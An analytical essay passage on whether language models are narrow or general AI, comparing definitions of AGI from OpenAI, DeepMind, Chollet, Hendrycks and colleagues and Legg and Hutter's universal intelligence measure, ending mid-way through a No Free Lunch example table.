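A language model's initial training objective, predicting the next word, is as simple as AlphaZero's. But the finished model can summarise a report, translate a letter and write a program. It can also do some new tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this with an invented word, "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model trained without the word can use its definition to look for examples.

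| | Objective | Method | Range | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deep Blue** | Narrow: win at chess | Narrow: handcrafted chess knowledge | Narrow | None |
| **AlphaZero** | Narrow: win at one game | Wider: the same for three games | Narrow: one game per network | Only by training a new network |
| **Language model** | Narrow: predict the next word | Wide: works on any text | Wide | Many, from the prompt |

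A system's training method and objective don't determine how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaZero's method was widely applicable but produced narrow players, and the language model can do a wide range of tasks even though it was trained on a narrow objective. A system can also do many tasks without being able to learn new ones. If engineers trained one network on fifty tasks chosen in advance, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would still call it narrow, because it could do only what its designers had planned for.

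### The argument from next-word prediction

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains how the training works. The model guesses the next word of a text, and a separate program then adjusts the strengths of its internal connections so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Many people conclude that such a model must be narrow:

- A language model only predicts the next word.
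- Predicting the next word is a single task.
- A system that does only one task is narrow.
- So a language model is narrow.

The phrase "only one task" is ambiguous because it can describe either the operation a system performs or what the system achieves by performing it. A clerk who writes letters, minutes and invoices is putting marks on paper in each case, but most people would say the clerk does several tasks.

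Erik J. Larson, a critic of claims about AGI, avoids this mistake with an argument about method. In Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), he holds that engineers begin every AI system with two steps. They represent the problem in a form a computer can handle, then specify a finite series of computations on that representation. For chess, these are a tree of possible moves and a search through it, and for language, strings of tokens (words or parts of words) and a prediction procedure. He argues that anyone who has done this has "already narrowed" the problem, so he calls language models "wide" but denies that they are general.

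This can't be right as a claim about range, because a universal Turing machine has equally fixed symbols and instructions and can still run any program. Larson must also claim that tokens and prediction in particular leave out something general intelligence requires. He gives two reasons. The first is that statistical information about language is not understanding, which is an objection about minds. The second is that the models invent facts and reason unreliably, which lowers their performance on many tasks but narrows their range only under a demanding standard of performance.

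### The reply that one task can contain many

Agüera y Arcas came to the opposite view after working on this kind of prediction. In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera/MIT Press, 2025), he recalls that his team at Google began building next-word models for a phone keyboard in 2015. Researchers at the time called text prediction "AI complete", meaning that nobody could do it properly without solving AGI, so they expected the models would always be mediocre.

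To complete "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is", one of Agüera y Arcas's examples, a predictor needs two facts and a division. In another example, Jen hadn't gone outside for days after her dog died, so her friends decided to do something. Completing that sentence well means working out what the friends thought Jen was feeling. Agüera y Arcas imagines giving each sentence five plausible endings, only one of which shows full understanding, so guessing would score 20 per cent. Any test that someone can put into words could take this form. Next-word prediction therefore contains every task that a person can do at a keyboard. He admits that the keyboard restriction is an enormous caveat, since it excludes walking the dog and folding laundry, but any job that people can do remotely is still included. He repeated the core of the argument to Musser in September 2026, calling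 language an "AGI-complete" task.

The reply shows that a narrow objective doesn't imply a narrow range of abilities. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced animals that write music. But the reply does not show that any particular model is general, because training a model to predict words doesn't guarantee that it will predict them well. Many predictions need no insight. A program that only counts which words follow which can complete "Humpty". Agüera y Arcas says that easy cases like this are more common than hard ones, which is why a small, mediocre model was useful on a phone. A model could therefore improve its average score for some time by learning shallow patterns, and only tests on the hard cases can show how far it has gone beyond them.

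Musser counters that language is a distinct faculty in humans. People whose brain damage has destroyed their ability to speak or understand words may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities.

The patients are weaker evidence against him than they first appear, because they show that reasoning can survive without language, whereas he claims that mastering language brings reasoning with it. A direct counterexample would be a person with perfect command of language who could not reason. Still, if the brain uses separate machinery for language and reasoning, a system that learned only from text might acquire language but little reasoning. His answer is a claim about how these models work internally, and Musser reports no experiment that supports it. Even if it is true, the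 reasoning that a model acquires with language could be poor.

### A threshold or a scale

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig seem to give both answers. They write that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes or no, but also that there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general. Later they call general intelligence continuous. Their evidence for continuity comes from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who studied how researchers score tests. On sums with five-digit numbers, small models get everything wrong and larger ones suddenly get most answers right. If the test includes easier sums and gives credit for each correct digit, the improvement becomes gradual.

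The two statements are compatible if they use "narrow" in different senses. Skill at a task can grow smoothly, but the ability to attempt tasks that nobody planned for looks more like a difference in kind, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig place the break between narrow and general AI there. Even that ability comes in degrees, because one model may manage a new task after a single example while another needs fifty or fails altogether.

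Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there could be a principled threshold for general intelligence. They hold that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use what it knows to reach many different goals in many different settings, and they see no neutral way to list and weigh all the possible goals and settings. They still accept that chess machines are narrow compared with humans by almost any plausible measure.

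If one system can do everything another can and more, it is wider, however the tasks are weighted. In most real pairs, though, each system can do something the other can't. For example, Deep Blue could play chess at the standard of a world champion and GPT-3 could not, so GPT-3's range did not include Deep Blue's, although almost everyone would call GPT-3 wider.

### Narrow tools with a controller

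Kurzweil expected AI to become less narrow as engineers combined many methods in one system, and language models can now use other programs for tasks they handle poorly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) extends the idea to networks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Under its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability could emerge from agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent were general. This would depend on shared communication standards and low deployment costs, since high costs would leave the network sparse.

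If "narrow" describes range, a collection of narrow programs is as broad as the set of tasks it can complete, however it is built. The ability to acquire new tasks is a harder test. Suppose a switchboard sends chess positions to Deep Blue, foreign texts to SYSTRAN and infections to MYCIN. It can't handle a request for a school timetable because none of its programs can make one. It also fails when a doctor wants treatment advice based on case notes in Russian, unless its builders planned for SYSTRAN and MYCIN to be used in sequence. A controller that could break up an unfamiliar problem, combine the programs and write a new one when necessary would pass, but most of the generality would then lie in the controller.

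*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It treats the language model as a store of patterns and argues that the main obstacle to AGI is the lack of a layer above it to check answers against the reasoning behind them and keep track of work in progress. If so, adding more specialised tools would not be enough to produce AGI.

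### An "adaptive" stage in between

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes an adaptive stage between narrow and general AI. Kriuk counts a system as narrow if a person has to change it whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters. An adaptive system makes the adjustment itself. By this standard, most large language models are narrow, because people rewrite their prompts, retrain them and choose which documents to feed them.

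Kriuk measures adaptivity by counting hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a system, such as how fast it learns. The index is

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ

where h is the number of settings a person must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a specialised system that people have tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs fifty settings, and the new system needs five and performs 95 per cent as well, its index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

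The index draws attention to labour that test scores leave out, such as the work of engineers who maintain a model that may look independent. But Kriuk's own examples undermine the idea of a stage between narrow and general AI. One is a program that tunes itself but can only solve one class of equations. Another is a large fixed model that people can prompt into many roles, which makes it general even though it doesn't adapt. Adaptivity and range are therefore separate, and a system can gain either without first gaining the other.

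The definition of "narrow" is also too broad if every prompt counts as outside adjustment. An employee changes what she does when her manager describes a new assignment, and nobody thinks this makes her narrow. Trying twenty wordings until a model does the task correctly is much more like tuning a machine. Kriuk partly allows for this difference by giving a model credit when the model, rather than a prompt engineer, does the adapting. The monograph's most useful contribution is this focus on who does the adapting when a system takes up a new task. The monograph is theoretical and has no new experiments, and Kriuk says that no fully adaptive system exists yet.

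### Whether all existing AI is narrow

EBSCO lists generating text, along with playing chess, as a specific task of narrow AI, and many writers say that all existing AI is narrow. This is close to true if they mean the training objective. Most of a language model's training is still next-word prediction, although developers now usually add training that rewards helpful answers. But a narrow objective can produce a wide range of abilities, so it is weak evidence that the model itself is narrow.

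If they mean the method in Larson's sense, the claim is true of every program a computer could run, so it doesn't show anything specific to present programs. If they mean, more narrowly, that people must build in the knowledge of each task by hand, the claim is true of Deep Blue but not of AlphaZero or a language model.

If "narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, language models are not narrow by any ordinary standard for written work. Kriuk, who calls them narrow, describes their coverage of tasks as "triumphant". Someone can still defend the label by requiring expert reliability on every task, or by including physical work such as folding laundry, but they should state that requirement.

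The claim is easiest to defend when it is about learning new tasks. A language model can learn a task from its prompt, but its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so any lasting change requires retraining or notes stored outside the model. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. This criticism doesn't dispute the range of tasks that models can already do, so it counts against calling them general only if general intelligence includes learning efficiently.

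## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

A language model that can do thousands of tasks but learns nothing lasting from doing them is AGI under some definitions and not under others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts the definitions along two axes. The first separates systems that can already do their tasks when they are built from systems that can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

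OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, falls under performance and important human tasks. François Chollet's falls under learning. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, has the widest range. The four ranges can't quite be ordered from narrowest to widest, because "anything important" and "anything humans can do" overlap without either including the other. Predicting how a protein folds is important but beyond unaided humans, and walking on one's hands is a human skill of no great importance.

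Goldfeder and colleagues, with Searle in mind, considered adding an axis for subjective experience, but decided against it because they know of no test that could settle whether a system has it. Their map also leaves out how well a system must perform, whether it needs a body, and how much it must do without supervision, so definitions close together on the map can differ on all three.

### OpenAI's charter and other company definitions

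OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" exclude a program that works well only while someone checks each step, and "outperform" means that equalling people is not enough. But the definition doesn't specify which people. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that such definitions could refer to the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average.

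"Most" is also unclear, because a majority of tasks may not account for a majority of working hours or wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more exact criterion, the Economic Turing Test. An AI agent passes the test for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money so that higher-paid jobs count for more.

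A system could also meet OpenAI's definition one year and fail it ten years later without getting any worse, because the economic value of different kinds of work changes as machines improve. If software did all bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping would make up very little of the total value of work, and most of the rest would come from work people still did better.

According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, Microsoft and OpenAI set a threshold of $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

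Small changes in wording matter a great deal in these definitions. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Such a system need only equal people, and it need not do physical tasks such as loading a lorry. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote that people often see AGI as the point at which an AI can "match human performance at all tasks". If the definition says "all" instead of "most", a critic needs only one exception to show that a system isn't AGI, and only one task that machines can never do to show that AGI is impossible.

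### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues, defines levels of AGI by comparing systems with specific groups of people. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of this grid, which lists the writing checker Grammarly as Expert Narrow AI, and Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI and placed no system at the higher general levels.

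The median of skilled adults is a demanding standard because the comparison group changes with the task. A system's Finnish translations are compared with those of people who know Finnish, and its audits with those of auditors. No one reaches that median in most skilled fields, so Competent AGI would have a wider range of abilities than any individual human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes this level to be the closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

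Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities rather than their inner processes, so Block's lookup-table robot would qualify as AGI if anyone could build it. They count cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill, but do not require physical ones. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, whereas OpenAI's definition combines autonomy with capability. A separate scale makes sense because a hospital might allow an excellent diagnostic system only to advise doctors, which would not make the system less capable. The top level of the autonomy scale, "AI as an Agent", means full autonomy and brings risks such as misalignment and concentration of power, according to the summary by Clark (2023) in *Import AI 348*.

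The grid's treatment of generality is cruder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise it for making every system either narrow or general. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered, and one level requires mastery of the majority of human cognitive domains. This is an improvement, but the count still depends on how finely someone divides the domains, since law could be one domain or twenty.

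### Chollet's definition by learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He rejected skill itself as the measure because engineers with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can make a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has little or no ability to generalise.

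The intuition comes from comparing two systems that begin with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice. The more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill. In outline, the measure is

intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has prepared for. Chollet's full version measures these quantities using algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something is the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

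Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, each starting with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 40 units of practice and the second needs 990. Their totals of knowledge and practice are 50 and 1,000, so the first is twenty times as efficient. A third program, whose builders typed in the winning strategy, might beat both at the game but would score close to zero for efficiency, because nothing in the game would be new to it.

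The formula yields a scale with no threshold for AGI. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) therefore concludes that generality is a matter of degree. The natural threshold to add is human efficiency across human tasks, since Chollet recommends judging general AI against people and giving it similar starting knowledge. That comparison is difficult because nobody knows how to measure the starting knowledge that evolution gives a newborn.

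In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by intelligence. The doubt seems right, since an eighty-year-old judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason about a hard case better than any of their colleagues.

Goldfeder and colleagues build on Chollet's definition but don't use comparison with humans as the goal, partly because they deny that humans are general. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. They don't specify what makes a task useful, which is a large gap because the range of the definition depends on it.

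They also argue that definitions based on learning are easier to test than those based on performance, because speed of adaptation is a clear measure, while the list of tasks to test is endless. But a tester who measures speed must still choose tasks from that list and decide when a system has learned them, so the endless list is a problem for both kinds of definition. Their table of failed definitions includes OpenAI's definition twice, once wrongly credited to Morris and colleagues. They fault it in one row for not being truly general and in the other for being impossible to assess.

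### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors define AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They score systems using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10 per cent, and count a total of 100 per cent as AGI.

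| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

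Many of the test questions are easy for people. One tests memory storage by asking about the main conflict in a film that the tester showed the system the previous weekend. Another tests retrieval by asking about Napoleon's South African campaign, and the system should notice that there wasn't one. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only two models, both of which had been superseded.

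Unlike DeepMind's method, this one takes into account how a system gets its results. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for tricks that hide a weakness, such as feeding a model a huge transcript because it can't form lasting memories. A man with amnesia who keeps good notes might do his job well. His work would count under OpenAI's definition, but his amnesia would still be a weakness under this one.

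The framework leaves out touch and movement because it is meant to measure minds, not the quality of sensors and motors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a fuller list of human abilities that also includes smell and bodily coordination. That aim justifies ignoring a weak motor, but not the skill of carrying a full tray through a crowd, which depends on control as much as on strength.

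Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable and that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent but had no memory storage would be badly impaired. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", which is risky because the remaining points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones.

The total also depends on the type of average used. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being good enough in every area and recalculates the totals with averages that give weak areas more influence. One such average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Under this average, GPT-5's total falls from 57 per cent to zero because it scored zero in at least one area.

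### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Range of tasks | Level | Do or learn | Physical tasks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's charter** | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Do | Included if valuable | Required |
| **Google DeepMind's short version** | Most cognitive tasks | At least equal to humans | Do | Left out | Not mentioned |
| **Microsoft (Suleyman)** | All tasks | Equal to humans | Do | Included | Not mentioned |
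| **Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI** | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Do, with learning as one of the tasks | Not required | Separate scale |
| **Chollet** | A chosen scope, ideally human | No threshold | Learn | Depends on the scope | Not measured |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | Ten human cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Do, with lasting memory as a tenth of the score | Left out | Not measured |
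| **Goldfeder and colleagues** | All human tasks and useful ones beyond them | Better than humans | Learn | Included | Not mentioned |
| **Legg and Hutter** | All computable environments | No threshold | Do | Included if computable | Assumed |

### Four test cases

Suppose a system can do every desk job as it is done on the day the system is released, but can learn nothing afterwards. It meets OpenAI's definition if desk work makes up most of the value of all work, though it will stop meeting it as tax rules and software change. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it could score 90 per cent at most. Chollet's measure gives it no credit for its finished skills, although the training process that produced it might score well. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would not count it as "full" AGI, which requires efficient learning as well as autonomy and expert performance at roughly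 all intellectual tasks.

The idea of a system that can do desk jobs but can't learn may be incoherent, because most desk jobs include remembering things like what a client wanted last week. If the system does this by rereading its files, people will disagree about whether it has learned anything.

A system that can learn anything, but only slowly, would fail every performance definition on its first day and could pass them all after enough time. The learning definitions disagree about such a system because "slowly" can mean that it needs many examples or that it takes a long time. A system that needs only three examples but thinks about them for a month is efficient by Chollet's measure, which counts experience, not hours. Goldfeder and colleagues would rate it lower because they want to minimise the time taken. These ratings would be reversed for a system that gets through three million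 examples in an afternoon.

A system that thinks superbly but can't move is AGI under the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Morris and colleagues, but not under Suleyman's. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on how much of the economic value of work comes from physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour obsolete, including physical work.

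The hardest system to classify is one that is expert in medicine, law and engineering but fails at a few things any child can do, such as counting the people in a photograph. OpenAI's definition allows for such failures because it says "most". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes the DeepMind levels as requiring a system to reach the threshold on most tasks, which would also allow for them. But the "minimum performance threshold" in *Defining AI Agents* could mean that the weakest task sets the level, in which case these failures would lower it. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, a system that fails only a test worth one point gets 99 per cent, which strictly isn't AGI.

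The choice of average matters again when a system lacks most of an ability. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and 10 per cent in visual processing has an ordinary average of 91 per cent and a geometric mean of about 79 per cent. Neither figure measures how much harm the weakness does in practice, which depends on how often other work relies on the missing skill. For example, a legal expert who can't count people in a photograph will misread some of the evidence.

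### The *Hinternet* essay

The Hinternet's *agi is impossible* (2025), by the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, starts from ChatGPT's definition of AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". One such task is speaking Karakalpak, the language of about 870,000 people in Uzbekistan. ChatGPT did this badly in March 2025, but Smith-Ruiu expects it to improve within two years. He then turns to a hypothetical village whose speech is only arguably Karakalpak, and to the private languages of households. He imagines twin boys who call cows "bows" to get a reaction from their mother, and lovers who murmur that they are "cleepy". He argues that these count as human tasks because people do them, and that no machine could master them all. He concludes that AGI is impossible unless people simply declare it achieved by leaving such tasks out.

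This argument depends on the words "any" and "can do". By its standard, no human being would have general intelligence either, because nobody speaks every village dialect. A reader, Ethan McCoy Rogers, made a related objection in the comments at The Hinternet. He read "a human" as one particular person with a certain education, and thought a machine that matched that person would be revolutionary even if it spoke only standard American English. Smith-Ruiu asked how anyone would choose the person, who might speak only Karakalpak. Rogers suggested market demand, which appalled Smith-Ruiu.

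In a later essay at The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu accepted that AGI's defenders never have in mind the definition he had attacked. He thought they would do better to describe a system "capable in principle of learning to perform any intellectual task". Such a machine wouldn't have to know Karakalpak already if it could work out the grammar and learn to converse, as a human linguist might.

The change removes most of the original argument. The boys' mother learns what "bow" means the first time she hears it, and a machine in the car might too. Smith-Ruiu had conceded in the first essay that a machine with access to everyone's private life could learn the rules of such games as they arose, a prospect he found horrifying. So the obstacle was access, and he had given no reason why a machine with access couldn't learn the games.

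He had also anticipated the reply that engineers could quickly adjust a system for each new dialect, and answered that by the same reasoning an English-only system would already be AGI. This answer works against a definition that lets engineers make the adjustments, but not against one that requires the machine to do its own learning.

Smith-Ruiu admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual" from his first argument, but stood by the point behind it. In his view, people talk, compete and calculate because they want love, fame or revenge, and describing their lives as a series of intellectual tasks leaves out most of what they do. That may well be true, and it is a reason to deny that AGI would do everything that matters to people. But it leaves open whether anyone could build AGI in the revised sense, and Smith-Ruiu did not go on to argue that this is impossible.

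In *Why AGI is impossible*, Bachman explicitly ties the impossibility claim to how AGI is defined. Bachman argues that if AGI must cover all human intellectual tasks, the models will never achieve it, because the signals that should reward good work are inconsistent in too many areas. Bachman proposes restricting AGI to tasks on which professionals agree about what good performance is. That would make the goal attainable by dropping the tasks that looked unattainable. The impossibility claim covers only machines that need consistent rewards to learn, and people become good novelists without such rewards.

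### Whether the term has a shared meaning

Aguilera Briones argues that "AGI" has no single shared referent and that more evidence about machines won't change this. He says the DeepMind levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's efficiency are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. He connects this with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, typically something like art or democracy, whose users disagree endlessly because applying the word is partly a way of praising something. Intelligence is similar because the word is a term of praise, the concept has many parts, and its rival users know that others use it differently.

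Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI fully fits Gallie's model of an essentially contested concept, because Gallie also required the rival sides to accept a common example. For AGI the obvious candidate is the human being, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the only existing example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that example. The dispute may therefore be deeper than Gallie's model allows, or the two sides may be using the same term for different things.

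One reply is that a question about AGI can be clear without a shared definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the step from AGI to superintelligence, sets aside the debate over definitions and uses "AGI" to mean roughly median human ability at most cognitive tasks. Stipulated definitions like this one can't be false, but some are more useful than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, and one of his examples was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales. OpenAI's definition is useful for forecasting employment, while the ten separate scores are more useful to an engineer looking for weaknesses.

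The reply is right about research. Whether a machine of a given type could reach the median on most cognitive tasks is a real question, and an argument that it could not do so deserves an answer, whatever the machine is called. The contested meaning of "AGI" only rules out going from that argument to the claim that "AGI is impossible" without defining the term.

A stipulated definition works less well in public disputes, where people with opposed interests must share it. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition also decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations, regulation and contracts. He proposes that public bodies examine what a definition measures, who wrote it, who profits from the result of applying it and who may revise it. He chose and scored the test cases for this procedure himself, and says that other people still need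 to try it. Whether or not the procedure works, a company whose contract terms change when AGI arrives has an interest in how the contract defines AGI.

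## Whether anything, human beings included, is fully general

Most definitions of AGI cover only tasks that people can do or will pay for. This makes AGI easier to imagine, but critics can object that a machine with a human range of abilities isn't general, since there are countless tasks that no human can do. If a definition covers every task instead, critics can object that nothing could satisfy it. Judging either objection requires an exact account of what intelligence over every task would be.

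### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will discover this by playing. Nobody tells the agent the rules in advance, so it needs both learning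 and skill to score well.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all computable ones, those whose responses (or the probabilities of those responses) a Turing machine could work out.
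- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. The rewards in any environment never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights could not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. If the question is which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one, which would be marked wrong.

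To see the effect of the weights, suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gets about 0.113 from the pair. An agent with the opposite results gets about 0.013. Deep Blue therefore scores very poorly by this measure. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, and usually repeats that action. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue can do nothing.

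AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No computer could run it. An agent that acts at random is at the other end of the scale.

Legg and Hutter don't know where humans belong on this scale. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain deals with information from the human senses, which makes it "quite specialised". A human might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

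### Why nobody can compute the score

The main obstacle to computing an agent's score is K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. We could look for that program by running all programs in order of length, but some of the shorter ones would still be running when we found a match. Because of the halting problem, no method can determine in every case whether they will ever finish, so we can keep finding shorter descriptions without knowing whether we have found the shortest.

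*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". A calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is. A practical test would have to sample environments by generating programs at random, run the agent in each, and combine the results.

This is a drawback for anyone who wants to test a machine, but it doesn't make the definition meaningless. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to defining randomness. Statisticians can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern, but they can never prove that it has none. If randomness were defined as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them. Legg and Hutter prefer a clean definition with imperfect tests.

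### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. The rules of chess take many lines in most languages but only one in a language with a built-in chess command. K is therefore relative to a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

Changing the reference machine can lengthen a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. Legg and Hutter thought this gave some protection against the effects of choosing a different machine, and expected simple reference machines to rank highly capable agents in much the same order. But the fixed amount can be large. If the program is 1,000 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with over 300 digits.

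*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage a bad choice of reference machine can do. For any computable policy, such as always turning left, there is an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent turns left, but gives no further reward once it turns right. On some reference machine, this environment has a very short description and therefore an enormous weight. AIXI using that machine expects almost no further reward if it turns right, so it keeps turning left unless its prospects there are already terrible. If turning right is actually harmless, AIXI never finds out, because an agent that always turns left can't distinguish a harmless environment from this one.

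The choice of reference machine also affects the scores. AIXI can score close to the minimum if its reference machine differs from the one used to set the weights. Any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum if the weights come from a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The result depends on choosing these machines perversely, so it doesn't show that ordinary choices would produce absurd rankings. But there is no accepted way to decide which machines are natural. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments simpler than about 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Even a measure that includes every computable environment therefore gives some of them much more weight than others, and people have to choose which ones.

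### The No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorems describe what happens if we favour no environment over any other. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about optimisation. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states the version for learning, which is that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases they haven't seen if we average evenly over all the functions they might have to learn.

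A small example shows why. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points. There are eight such functions, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the values at the first two points and predicts the third. If it sees 0 and 0, the function must be 000 or 001, and either prediction is right for one of these and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of values it might see. The first two values therefore carry no information about the third, and every learner is right half the time on average over the eight functions.

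Now suppose the functions are not equally common. The two constant functions, 000 and 111, each have probability 1/4, and the other six each have probability 1/12. One learner predicts whichever value it has seen more often and guesses if there is a tie.

| Values seen | Functions that fit | Probability of seeing them | Prediction | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 |
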